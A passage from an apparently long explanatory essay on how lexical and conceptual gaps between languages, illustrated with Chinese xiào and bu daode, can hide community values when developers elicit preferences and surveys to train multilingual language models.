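# Conceptual gaps in multilingual models and their effect on eliciting diverse human values

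## What is a conceptual gap, and how could it hide a value?

A conceptual gap exists where a speaker, a survey or an AI model lacks a concept or has only a blurred version of it. Linguists and philosophers have long studied such gaps between people. The gaps now matter to AI developers too, who increasingly learn what people value through large language models, programs that generate text after training on vast amounts of it. The models write the answers people choose between, help turn surveys into training data, and sort free text into categories. If a community thinks about right and wrong using a concept that has no ready equivalent in English, or in the vocabulary a model normally uses, the concept could be lost during this work. The developer's record of that community's values would then be incomplete, and nothing in it would show that a concept was missing.

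A value concept is any concept people use to say what is good, right, admirable or owed. Examples include fairness, face (a person's standing in the eyes of others) and filial duty (what a grown child owes to parents). Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value, such as surveying them, interviewing them or asking them to choose between two chatbot answers.

### Missing words and missing concepts

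A lexical gap is a concept that one language expresses in a single word and another language does not. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) uses this strict definition, so a concept counts as a gap even if the other language can express it in a phrase. One of its examples is Japanese *komorebi*, sunlight filtering through trees. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition, in which a fixed phrase such as "elder brother" fills the gap but a free combination such as "father's elder brother" does not.

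The choice of definition affects whether a language counts as having a gap for a value. Chinese has a one-syllable word for filial duty, *xiào*, and English has the set phrase "filial piety". Under the strict definition, English has a gap here. Under the lenient one, it depends on whether an average English speaker understands the phrase, which is uncertain. An advantage of the strict definition is that nobody has to judge which phrases are fixed.

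Any language can lack words that others have. Korean has words for cooked and uncooked rice but none for rice in general. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) compares eight languages on nine sibling concepts, and none of the languages has concise terms for all nine. Japanese speakers ordinarily have to choose between "elder brother" and "younger brother", and Khishigsuren and colleagues found that leading translation systems of the time translated "My brother is younger than me" into Japanese as "My elder brother is younger than me". Japanese speakers still understand the general idea of a brother, so a lexical gap does not necessarily come with a conceptual one.

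For values, we can distinguish three situations. First, a language may have no single word for a concept, so people need a phrase or a paragraph to express it and probably do so less often. Second, a language may have a near-equivalent with a different meaning. "Respect for parents" overlaps with *xiào*, but a man can respect his parents while living on another continent and never sending them money. This mismatch is harder to notice because dictionaries list a match. Jung and colleagues point out that multilingual lexical resources often map gap words to approximate translations. Third, there may be a concept that everyone knows but hardly anyone uses, which a dictionary would not reveal. English speakers can define "honour", but few would give it as their reason for lending money to a cousin.

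### Where the question came from

The philosophical root of the idea is Miranda Fricker's 2007 account of epistemic injustice, the wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that one form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when prejudice built into a society's shared concepts leaves a gap that keeps some people from making sense of an important part of their experience. Fricker's best-known case is Carmita Wood, who left her job because of what people now call sexual harassment, before that concept was in circulation. On the form, she gave "personal reasons" for quitting, an answer that left out what had happened, and her claim for unemployment insurance failed.

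Later philosophers, including Anderson, thought Fricker was slow to see that a marginalised group may have a well-developed concept that everyone else lacks. Goetze developed this point under the name "hermeneutical dissent", separating people who cannot understand their own experience from people who understand it but cannot communicate it to others. Speakers in multilingual cases mostly look like the second group. Mandarin speakers understand *xiào* but have difficulty when they must express it in somebody else's vocabulary. Fricker's account also requires prejudice, whereas a gap in a model might come only from thin data, so calling the gap an injustice takes a further argument. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) make such an argument in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, and use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a system lacks the frameworks to interpret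 people's experience.

In *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024) say a technology has language modelling bias if it handles some languages distinctly worse than others on comparable input. They measure this bias as the standard deviation of performance across languages divided by the mean performance.

Their clearest example is the Open Multilingual Wordnet, a database that links words across languages through English word meanings. Because a Swahili word for uncooked rice and a Japanese word for cooked rice are both linked to English "rice", the database treats them as translations of each other. Bella and colleagues calculate that its structure can express 68% of the correct links for English and 49–51% for the Asian languages they tested. A second version, which does not depend on English meanings, can express 86–92% across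 all nine languages. The test used 32 concepts from domains chosen because languages differ in them, so these figures apply to hard cases, not ordinary vocabulary.

They also distinguish between two reasons a system might do badly in a language. More data can help if the system was trained on too little of the language, but it won't help if the system's design cannot represent the concept.

### How a model learns from text, and then from choices

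A multilingual model gets most of its concepts in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge multilingual collection. English usually dominates that collection. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) note that about 90% of the pretraining documents for Meta's Llama 2 were English, compared with about 40% of Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Most developers do not publish such figures, so they estimated them by having each model generate 100,000 passages and counting the languages. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well (a rank correlation of about 0.8). They also found that scores on tests of Japanese cultural knowledge rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text specifically. Those tests mostly cover facts, so a model could pass them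 and still handle Japanese values badly.

A large share of English in the training data is not necessarily harmful. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that adding English text did not reduce performance in other languages, provided they had enough text of their own. When English displaced other languages within a fixed budget, performance in them did not fall until English reached about 40%. The concern is therefore how much text each language has, and some widely spoken languages have very little. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese, which has over 69 million speakers and a minimal online presence, with Icelandic, which has a far larger presence but only some 320,000 speakers. Filters can also remove text before training starts. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice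 in Language Models*, audited four automatic filters that remove undesirable content from training collections and three that screen models in use. They found that these filters disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans.

A language model represents each word or text as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so researchers can use the distance between embeddings to estimate how close two meanings are. Jung and colleagues put Korean and English emotion words into the frame "I am X", took the embeddings from bilingual models, and looked up each word's nearest neighbour in the other language. In well over 90% of the configurations they tried, words without a one-word translation were farther from their nearest neighbours than other words were. A model might still represent a Korean emotion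 perfectly well, but in a region of the embedding space where English has no word.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an untuned Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then followed this with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law. Developers turn such a model into a usable assistant by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then on preferences.

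A preference dataset contains prompts, two or more candidate answers to each, and a record of which answer people chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and candidates $A$ and $B$, with scores $r$,

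$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance; the larger the difference, the more the odds favour the higher-scoring answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers direct methods alongside RLHF. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It replaces the score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$, which measures how much more probable answer $y$ has become under the model in training, $\pi$, than under its starting version, $\pi_0$, with $\beta$ setting the scale. Training then makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

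When a person chooses between two candidate answers, only the difference between them affects her choice. Suppose, as a simplification, that her score for an answer is a sum of terms, one for each value she cares about. If neither answer touches on filial duty, that term is zero for both, however much weight she gives it, so her choice carries no information about that value.

### What a "pluralistic" model would have to do

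Preference training of this kind has a single target. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that it fits models to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Pluralistic alignment instead tries to reflect the variety of human values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

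Under Overton pluralism, the model covers the range of reasonable views: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep things as they are. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Under steerable pluralism, someone states a perspective, say priority for people with limited mobility, and the model follows it faithfully. Distributional pluralism is about frequencies. If half of a population wants broad expansion, the model should give that answer half the time:

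$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $P_M$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people in group $g$ who give it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used benchmarks for this aim, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, both built on opinion surveys.

A conceptual gap would interfere with each of these in a different way. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the range of views by surveying people and grouping replies with similar meanings, but a reply about filial duty could easily end up in a group about caring for one's family. Nobody can steer a model towards a perspective they have no way of describing. A model can also match the distribution of survey answers perfectly even if the survey offered no option for the value in question, so a perfect match is no evidence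 that the model has captured that value.

How accurate a model appears also depends on which group is measured. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose some option. A model that swaps the two figures is off by 60 points for each group but still matches the overall 50%. Similarly, a good average could hide that a model lacks a concept that matters to only one community.

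### One value, four places to lose it

Suppose a developer wants its model to give good advice in Taiwan and recruits people there to compare answers. One of them, a 34-year-old accountant whose parents are in their seventies, recently turned down a job in Vancouver. If a friend asked her why, she would say it was a matter of *xiào*.

Somebody first has to choose the questions. If the prompts are coding problems, recipes and a few political controversies, the accountant could answer them sincerely for a week without mentioning filial duty, because none of them is about what children owe their parents.

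Suppose the set does include such a question, written by an English-speaking team and then translated into Chinese: "Can you move abroad and still respect your parents?" She answers that of course you can. She would have hesitated if she had been asked whether you can move abroad and still be *xiào*. The translation is accurate, but the meaning of *xiào* was already missing from the English question because the team had used the word "respect".

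A model then writes the candidate answers. Suppose the prompt is from someone with a job offer overseas and ageing parents. One answer recommends putting career first and setting healthy boundaries. The other suggests listing pros and cons and talking honestly with the parents about everyone's feelings. The annotator picks the second because it at least considers the parents. Her choice enters the dataset as a preference for lists and honest talks. It doesn't show how much she values filial duty, because neither answer appeals to that duty and its term cancels out of the comparison.

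Some projects also collect reasons. She writes that her parents raised her and that leaving them now would be wrong, and another model sorts this reason into a value taxonomy, a fixed list such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Filial duty is not one of the ten, though tradition, conformity and benevolence are all close. If the model labels her reason "tradition", it gets the same label as the reason of someone who is fond of old festivals.

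This last loss is the easiest to repair, as long as somebody kept her original words. When the loss happens earlier, there may be no record of what was lost. The example is deliberately pessimistic. A real annotator might reject both answers, or write a better one if the interface allows it, and a current model might well mention *xiào* unprompted when the user writes in Chinese.

### Three explanations for the same silence

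Filial duty is missing from the data in each version of the story. People who discuss the problem tend to treat three explanations as one, though each calls for a different fix.

1. The model lacks the concept. Perhaps it saw too little relevant text, or filters removed it. It would then do badly even when a user asks about *xiào* directly, for instance by treating it as a synonym for respect. More or better training text is the obvious remedy.
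2. The model has the concept but does not use it by default. Default behaviour is what a model says when nothing in the prompt steers it towards a culture or value. Such a model would discuss *xiào* competently with a user who raises it, and hand everyone else the list of pros and cons. More pretraining text might change little here; different preference data, or different prompts, might change a lot.
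3. Nobody asked. The model may be fine, and the survey, prompt set or taxonomy simply has no place for the value. The repair is a better question or a longer list, with no change to any model.

More than one of these can be true at once, and the third can cause the second. If filial duty never decides which response is preferred in a comparison, preference training never rewards a model for mentioning it. The first two are hard to tell apart because either would fit a model that leaves filial duty out of ordinary advice. A correct definition of *xiào* proves little, since a model can reproduce a dictionary entry. Unfamiliar cases are more informative if judgments based on *xiào* and on respect would differ, such as a daughter who phones every Sunday and speaks of her parents with admiration but leaves all the work of caring for them to her brother.

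## How much do languages differ in their words for values?

Filial duty is one example of how languages differ in their words for values, and anyone looking for others could easily find them. To learn how much languages differ overall, researchers have to compare many of them by the same method. The largest comparisons cover general vocabulary and emotions, so they offer only indirect evidence about words for values. The most relevant studies examine moral words, but in only a few languages.

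### What dictionaries spend their space on

Linguists often claim that a language has unusually many words for something its speakers care about, as Mongolian does for horses. *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (2025), whose first author is Temuulen Khishigsuren, tests 163 such claims from earlier literature against 1,574 bilingual dictionaries. It confirms 147 of them (90%).

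The same team describes the method in *Do Inuit languages really have many words for snow?* (Kemp, Vylomova and colleagues, 2025). The dictionaries translate between English and 616 other languages. Many are under copyright, so the team could see only how often each word appeared in each dictionary. They used an English word's share of the dictionary's text to measure how much vocabulary the other language has for that concept. For example, if "duty" makes up 40 of every 100,000 words in one dictionary and about 10 in most others, the first dictionary's language gets a high score for duty, even though nobody has counted its words for duty. Two of the claims the team confirmed are about concepts close to values: Japanese has many words related to obligation and duty, and Hindi has many related to love.

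The 16 claims that failed may still be true. Kemp told Fogarty, in *How can there be hundreds of words for snow?*, that most failures probably reflect limits of the data. For example, Hindi did not score highly for "doctor", perhaps because doctors appear in dictionaries' example sentences for every language.

More seriously for our purposes, the method can only score concepts that have an English word. Japanese *komorebi* adds a little to the counts for "sunlight" and "trees" but gets no score of its own. The method would hardly work for "face" meaning social standing either, because the English word usually means the front of the head. Kemp thinks a different reference language would change little for snow or rain but could matter more for emotions and values. Scientific American's *Linguists Find Proof of Sweeping Language Pattern Once Deemed a 'Hoax'* also notes that some dictionaries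 are centuries old and may reflect what colonisers wanted, such as translating the Bible. A missionary's dictionary might well have many entries for sin and few for the issues local people argued about.

If a language has many words for a value, its speakers probably talk about that value a lot. *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages* compares more than a thousand concepts and reports that the ones people mention most often, averaged over dozens of languages, are also the ones most languages have a word for. But people also talk about what they are short of. Kemp and colleagues found that some of the languages with the most vocabulary for rain come from South Africa, which gets only moderate rainfall. Similarly, a language with a dozen words for loyalty might belong to people who are unusually loyal, or to people who worry about betrayal.

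### When one word covers two concepts

Dictionaries also match words that only partly overlap in meaning. One way to detect this is to look at what else each word means. *From Text to Thought* uses English "funny" (humorous and odd) and Russian *ruka* (arm and hand) to explain colexification, where a language expresses two concepts with one word. This often happens when speakers see the concepts as similar, so colexifications roughly show which concepts people group together.

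*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) drew such maps for 24 emotion concepts, using a database of 2,474 languages. The Persian word *ænduh* covers grief and regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* covers grief and anxiety. A dictionary could translate both words as "grief", but Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers as closer to anxiety.

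Jackson and colleagues built a network for each of 20 language families, with a link between two emotions wherever a language uses one word for both. They split each network into clusters and measured how well the clusters of different families matched. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, goes through every pair of emotions and checks whether two families agree on keeping the pair together or apart. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which they agree, and $E$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

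$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R-E}{1-E}$$

Identical clusters score 1, and chance agreement scores 0. Suppose one family groups grief with regret and anxiety with fear, and another groups grief with anxiety and regret with fear. They agree on two of the six pairs, since both separate grief from fear and regret from anxiety. That is less than the five ninths expected on average from random groups of two, so these families score −0.5.

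The average similarity score was 0.09 for emotions, barely above chance, and 0.35 for colours. Some networks had so few links that their scores were artificially low, so Jackson and colleagues also averaged only the comparisons that clearly beat chance. The averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours, so emotions still varied more. The Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, grouped anxiety with fear, while the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese, grouped it with grief and regret. Some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love. If a survey in one of those languages asked whether love is a good reason to help a stranger, a "yes" might mean something quite different from a "yes" in English.

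In the same data, whether an emotion is pleasant and how much it arouses the body were the best predictors of which emotions cluster together in nearly every language family. Dominance, certainty and sociability were much weaker predictors. So languages seem to share the coarse distinctions but differ in the finer ones, and we would expect most differences between values to be among the finer ones.

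Colexification is an imperfect sign of similarity, though. UPF's *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026) describes a search for universal patterns of word reuse in 1,995 languages from 193 families. According to *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must*, a post about the same research, languages reuse words for economy but keep them distinct enough for listeners to tell meanings apart in context. Two closely related values might therefore have separate words because speakers often need to distinguish them. This evidence also doesn't deal with values directly. *From Text to Thought* recommends comparing languages' moral values in this way, but Jackson and colleagues compared only emotions and colours.

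### Do translations mean the same thing?

A third approach measures semantic alignment, which is how closely the relationships between words in one language match those between their translations in another. It uses the distances between the words' embeddings.

Take the words for family, food and justice, and suppose their distances in three languages are as follows.

| Pair | Language A | Language B | Language C |
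|---|---|---|---|
| family–food | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| family–justice | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| food–justice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The distances in A and B have a correlation of 1, so the words align perfectly. The correlation between A and C is about −0.14. All three languages have a word for justice, and a dictionary would list them as translations of each other, but speakers of C, unlike speakers of A, write about justice in connection with family.

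Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Words for numbers, quantities and relatives aligned best, ahead of words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts. Words for relatives can align well even though kinship is also a common source of lexical gaps, because alignment studies start from pairs of translated words. Such a study can show that "brother" has similar semantic neighbours across languages, but it would miss a language that has no such word.

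Studies disagree on whether abstract words such as "justice" are harder to align across languages than concrete ones such as "bread". Thompson and colleagues found no relationship between concreteness and alignment. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues found a strong one in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023). They sorted words into ten bands by how concrete people judged them to be, and measured alignment between 35 languages within each band. More concrete bands aligned better, with a correlation of 0.82 in Wikipedia articles.

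They attribute the disagreement to method. Thompson and colleagues took words from 21 chosen domains and compared each word only with its 100 nearest neighbours, whereas Lewis and colleagues sampled about 10,000 words at random and compared all of them with each other. The second method seems better for studying values, because a value's links to distant topics are often what matter, such as whether food or money has anything to do with justice. Lewis and colleagues found that these distant links vary most between languages. Languages tend to have similar clusters of words, such as those about religion or food, but differ in how the clusters relate to each other.

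Lewis and colleagues translated their word list with Google Translate, which could easily make more mistakes with abstract words. Their second source of data needed no translation. People from the same 35 language backgrounds had written 38,500 short essays in English for a test of English as a foreign language, and the correlation with concreteness was still 0.78. The writers appear to have carried associations from their first language into English, which Lewis and colleagues call a "semantic accent". However, both sources are fairly formal writing, and people may discuss values differently at home.

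The best recent evidence for common structure comes from Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*. They described about a thousand concepts in 53 languages by their closeness to 13 basic dimensions supported by brain research, including colour, taste, number, emotion and social life. Concepts matched better across languages when described this way than when compared with the whole vocabulary, with average correlations of 0.63 and 0.42 on a transformed scale.

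That regularity is real, but its 13 dimensions are too coarse to show whether words for values mean the same thing across languages. *Xiào* and "respect" would presumably both score high on social life and low on colour and taste. A moral word and its translation could have the same scores on all 13 dimensions and still imply different duties, such as what a son owes his mother.

### What people call "immoral"

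Only a few of the thousands of words in these studies were moral words. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues studied just one, "immoral". They asked which behaviours Chinese and Western people call immoral, and whether harm is what those behaviours have in common.

Their Chinese questionnaires translated "immoral" as *bu daode*, a choice they checked more thoroughly than most surveys would. They consulted dictionaries and official usage, then tested the translation on 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. When 16 of the students were asked to translate "immoral" themselves, 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 were given a choice between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*.

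In the first study, 609 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and mainland China completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most common kinds of answer in both Western groups, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. The reverse was true of spitting in the street.

The Chinese students may not have thought of killing, so the second study showed 480 new students a list of 26 behaviours. They could label each one as immoral, as wrong but not best described as immoral, or as not wrong. In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of Westerners. Only 42% in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of Westerners. The other 58% in Beijing said killing was wrong but that "immoral" wasn't the best word for it, possibly because they regarded it as a matter for the law.

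In the third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China labelled the same behaviours and rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was. Buchtel and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the share of people who called each behaviour immoral.

| | Correlation with harmfulness | Correlation with incivility |
|---|---|---|
| American participants | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Chinese participants | 0.27 | 0.83 |

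The two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80. So the Chinese participants recognised harm, but they mostly did not use *bu daode* to describe it.

The Hong Kong results suggest that translation alone doesn't explain the differences. Students there read the same Chinese word as students in Beijing, yet their answers fell about halfway between those of the Beijing and Western groups. The share of participants who called a behaviour immoral differed by an average of 15 percentage points between Hong Kong and Beijing, 14 between Hong Kong and the Western group, and 26 between Beijing and the Western group. People can evidently mean different things by the same written word. However, most participants in the first two studies were young students, and older people might have answered differently.

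Chinese might have a better match for "immoral" than *bu daode*. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for one by asking some participants to list immoral behaviours (*bu daode* in Chinese) and others to list "uncultured" ones (*bu wenming*). Seven of the ten most frequent examples of *bu daode*, including being loud, littering and spitting, were also among the ten most frequent examples of *bu wenming*, while the two English lists shared only stealing. Of the American participants, 82% gave killing as an example of immorality, but only one of the Chinese participants who listed *bu daode* behaviours did.

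Dranseika and colleagues then tried two other Chinese terms. *Bu hefa*, which means unlawful, produced the list closest to the American one, with stealing, rape, killing and cheating near the top. *Bu lunli*, roughly "contrary to proper human relations", elicited insults, fights, adultery and unfilial conduct. They conclude that none of these terms translates "immoral". Chinese seems to have separate words for offences against public decency, against people one has a relationship with, and against the law, all of which English speakers can call immoral.

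This matters for people who care about *xiào*, such as the accountant in Taipei. Of the 57 people asked about *bu daode*, 4 mentioned failing to provide for one's parents, while 10 of the 52 asked about *bu lunli* mentioned unfilial conduct. None of the 20 most frequent American examples of immorality concerned parents. The numbers are small, and the two Chinese groups came from different sources (one mostly from universities, the other from a paid online panel), so we shouldn't rely on the exact figures. But filial duty seems to become more or less visible depending on which Chinese word the researcher uses for "moral".

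Berniūnas found a similar problem in Mongolia. The usual Mongolian translation of "morality" is *yos surtakhuun*, which combines a word for custom with a word for teaching. In *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (2020), he reported that Mongolians asked to list examples did not typically connect the term with harm or unfairness, a connection Western psychologists would expect. He considered the evidence preliminary.

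If a survey translates "moral" by its dictionary equivalent, each population may therefore be answering a different question. Suppose a developer asks people in Chicago and Beijing whether various acts are immoral, and lets them answer only "yes" or "no". On the figures above, most people in Beijing would say that killing isn't immoral. The developer could conclude that they tolerate murder, and train a model accordingly. Buchtel and colleagues avoided this mistake by offering a third option. The usual safeguard is to have a second translator put the question back into English, but that would not have helped, since nearly every bilingual they asked thought *bu daode* was a correct translation.

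It would be safer to ask whether specific acts are wrong, and why, without using the word "moral". Dranseika and colleagues mention a separate study in which they described wrongdoings without using "immoral" or *bu daode*. Chinese participants still treated breaches of convention as moral matters more often than Americans did. Some of the difference therefore lies in how people judge, and even a perfect translation would not remove it.

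### Wierzbicka's key words

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has made the best-known case that individual words carry a culture's values. In *Understanding Cultures through Their Key Words* (1997), she argued that every language has some especially revealing words, which people use often, build set phrases around and rely on when they judge each other. One of her examples is Japanese *giri*, a duty to others that comes from one's position or past favours. Another is "dob in", which Australians use for informing on someone to the authorities. The phrase implies disapproval of the informer, so choosing between it and "reporting misconduct" means taking a side.

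Wierzbicka thought that ordinary translation hides such judgments, because it explains one culture's key word with another's. Defining *xiào* as "respect" brings in all the assumptions English speakers have about respect. Her alternative was to paraphrase each word using a few dozen very simple concepts that she believed every language can express, such as "someone", "do", "want", "good", "bad" and "because". Here is a rough attempt at *xiào* in her style, though not one of her own paraphrases:

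> This person's mother and father did many good things for this person for a long time. Because of this, this person wants to do good things for them. It is bad if this person does not do this.

A paraphrase of "respect" would describe thinking well of someone, and perhaps not wanting to say certain things to them. It would not mention years of care or anything owed in return. A speaker of either language can compare the two paraphrases, see where the concepts differ, and dispute any line that seems wrong. The method is therefore useful even to someone who doubts that the simple concepts are universal.

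Some evidence suggests that part of her list is at least very widespread. In *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) looked for the concepts that share words with the most other emotions across many languages. The four that stood out were good, want, bad and love, and the first three are on Wierzbicka's list. Jackson and colleagues' finding that languages separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions is consistent with this. All languages may well share a basic vocabulary of evaluation and differ in the more complex concepts they build from it, and Wierzbicka held roughly this view.

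She also held that "morality" is not part of the shared vocabulary, because some languages have no word for it. The philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Dranseika and colleagues quote, argues that if a distinction between moral and non-moral norms were fundamental to human thought, every language would have words for it, as every language does for good and bad. This inference is suggestive at best, since a missing word doesn't prove a missing concept.

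Critics of key words most often complain that researchers pick exotic examples. Wierzbicka conceded that no objective procedure identifies a key word, and that a linguist has to make the case for each one. The history of "Eskimo words for snow" shows how such examples can be exaggerated. Scientific American recounts that the anthropologist Franz Boas reported four Inuit words for snow in the 1880s, and that retellings had raised the number to 100 by 1984. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum later called the whole story a hoax. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a word. Language Log's *Linguistic relativity* explains that Inuit languages have about as many basic roots for snow as English does, but their grammar lets speakers build many more words from each root.

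The dictionary study partly answers the complaint. It scored every language the same way, and Eastern Canadian Inuktitut came first for snow out of 616 languages. Of 163 claims, 147 held up, which suggests that linguists had not simply been inventing their examples. But somebody had found each of those claims interesting enough to publish, so the 90% success rate doesn't tell us how much vocabularies differ on average. Most of the famous examples also concern snow, horses or smells, which are easier to check than *giri*.

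English should be examined in the same way. Kemp told Fogarty that, according to Wierzbicka and colleagues, English has an unusually large stock of verbs for what people do by speaking, such as "promise", "suggest" and "recommend". In a later book, Wierzbicka argued that "fair", in its everyday sense, is a peculiarly English concept with no exact equivalent in other European languages. If she is right, a survey that starts from fairness and translates it into 40 languages is applying an English key word to speakers of other languages. The linguist Lynne Murphy asked in Scientific American which concepts would have stood out in English if researchers had started from Spanish, Chinese or Malayalam.

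### A database of gaps

The most suitable place to look for value words that a language lacks is the Universal Knowledge Core, a multilingual database that records gaps explicitly. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2024) explains its design. One layer contains concepts, independent of any particular language, and a second contains a lexicon for each language, which links its words to those concepts. If a language is known to have no word for a concept, its lexicon marks the gap, so users can distinguish "this language has no word" from "nobody has checked". A concept that only one language expresses stays in that language's lexicon until there is evidence that a second language shares it. One example is beef from a cow slaughtered in the Islamic way, which has its own term in Arabic.

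Editors have often filled such databases by translating an English word list and noting where translation fails, which misses concepts that English lacks. Khalilia and colleagues therefore had people compare vocabularies in both directions. Each worker saw a word and its definition in one language, along with all the words for the same topic in their native language, and either picked an equivalent or reported a gap. An expert then checked the results. For food words, 24 workers found 1,532 gaps in English relative to Arabic and 608 in Arabic relative to English. Another 12 compared Indonesian with Banjarese, a regional language of Indonesia, and found 951 gaps.

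Kinship has the largest coverage by far. The kinship collection that Khishigsuren and colleagues built in 2022 lists 198 concepts and 37,370 gaps in 699 languages. They could infer many of the gaps without asking speakers about each word because the anthropologist George Murdock had already recorded how hundreds of societies classify their relatives.

Nothing comparable exists for values. Khalilia and colleagues list the topics on which languages are known to differ most, including food, religion, family, colours, body parts, pain, and cutting and breaking things, but the list doesn't include morality. A few values will be recorded under other topics, as the rule about slaughter is under food. Filial duty would not appear in the kinship records, however, because they cover whom a language calls "father" but not a son's duties to him.

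This is partly because of what anthropologists chose to record, but words for values are also harder to enter. About six facts, such as sex, generation and relative age, define almost any relative, and two people who know them will agree on whether a language has a word for "mother's younger sister". No such set of facts defines *xiào*. Its definition has to be written in some language, probably English, and the worker then has to decide whether "filial piety" or "respect for parents" is close enough.

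The database also records only whether words match, yes or no, while many value words are near-equivalents. Workers given "immoral" and *bu daode* in a task like Khalilia's would almost certainly report a match, as nearly all of Buchtel's bilingual students did, and the database would then show no gap.

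## Does a missing word, or a missing survey item, hide what people value?

Languages differ in their words for values, but this may not matter much, because people often talk about things they have no word for. An English speaker who turns down a job abroad can say "I can't leave my parents after everything they did for me". Her friends will understand, even if none of them has heard the Chinese word *xiào*.

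### Using a phrase instead of a word

Speakers can combine existing words to express new meanings. Linguists call this compositionality, and many of them think it makes all languages equally expressive. Roman Jakobson argued in 1959 that speakers of any language can convey any experience, and that languages differ "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". Japanese speakers usually have to specify whether a brother is older or younger, while English speakers can choose whether to. In 1967 Ronald Langacker gave the example of a unicorn with a flower growing out of each nostril. Presumably no language has a word for this, but anyone who reads the phrase can imagine it.

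The argument assumes that both sides are equally familiar with the idea. Explaining a speeding ticket to someone who has never lived with traffic laws takes more than a phrase, whatever language they speak. Similarly, a Canadian may find *xiào* hard to grasp because they lack experience of the family life around it, rather than a word for it.

Jakobson was probably right about what people can express, but they may still communicate less well with a phrase than with a single word. Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023) tested this in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*. They chose ten English category words with no common equivalent in Chinese, and ten Chinese ones with none in English. For instance, English "beverages" includes both wine and juice, whereas Chinese has separate words for alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. Chinese *tiáowèipǐn* covers whatever people use to season food while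 cooking, such as soy sauce, sugar and pepper.

In the experiment, 157 people acted as Directors. Each saw grids of nine words, three of them highlighted, and wrote a clue for those three without using any word from the grid. Two of the other six words were chosen to mislead. For example, when the highlighted words were wine, coffee and juice, the misleading words were vinegar and oil. Another 210 people, the Matchers, then saw the same grids without the highlighting and used the clues to try to pick the three words. Directors and Matchers always shared a language, and both groups saw categories from both languages.

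Matchers found more of the highlighted words when their own language had a word for the category.

| | Chinese speakers | English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese categories | 87% | 82% |
| English categories | 83% | 88% |

Rissman and colleagues also subtracted the share of other words Matchers picked by mistake. After this subtraction, Matchers scored 74% when their language lacked a word for the category and about 79% when it had one.

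The benefit seems to come from saying the word. Directors used the category word in fewer than half of the clues where they could have, and when they gave a different clue, the advantage disappeared. The advantage was also larger for categories whose word Directors used more often (a correlation of 0.74). Their use of the word ranged from 96% of clues for *tiáowèipǐn* to 8% for *shuǐyù* (bodies of water).

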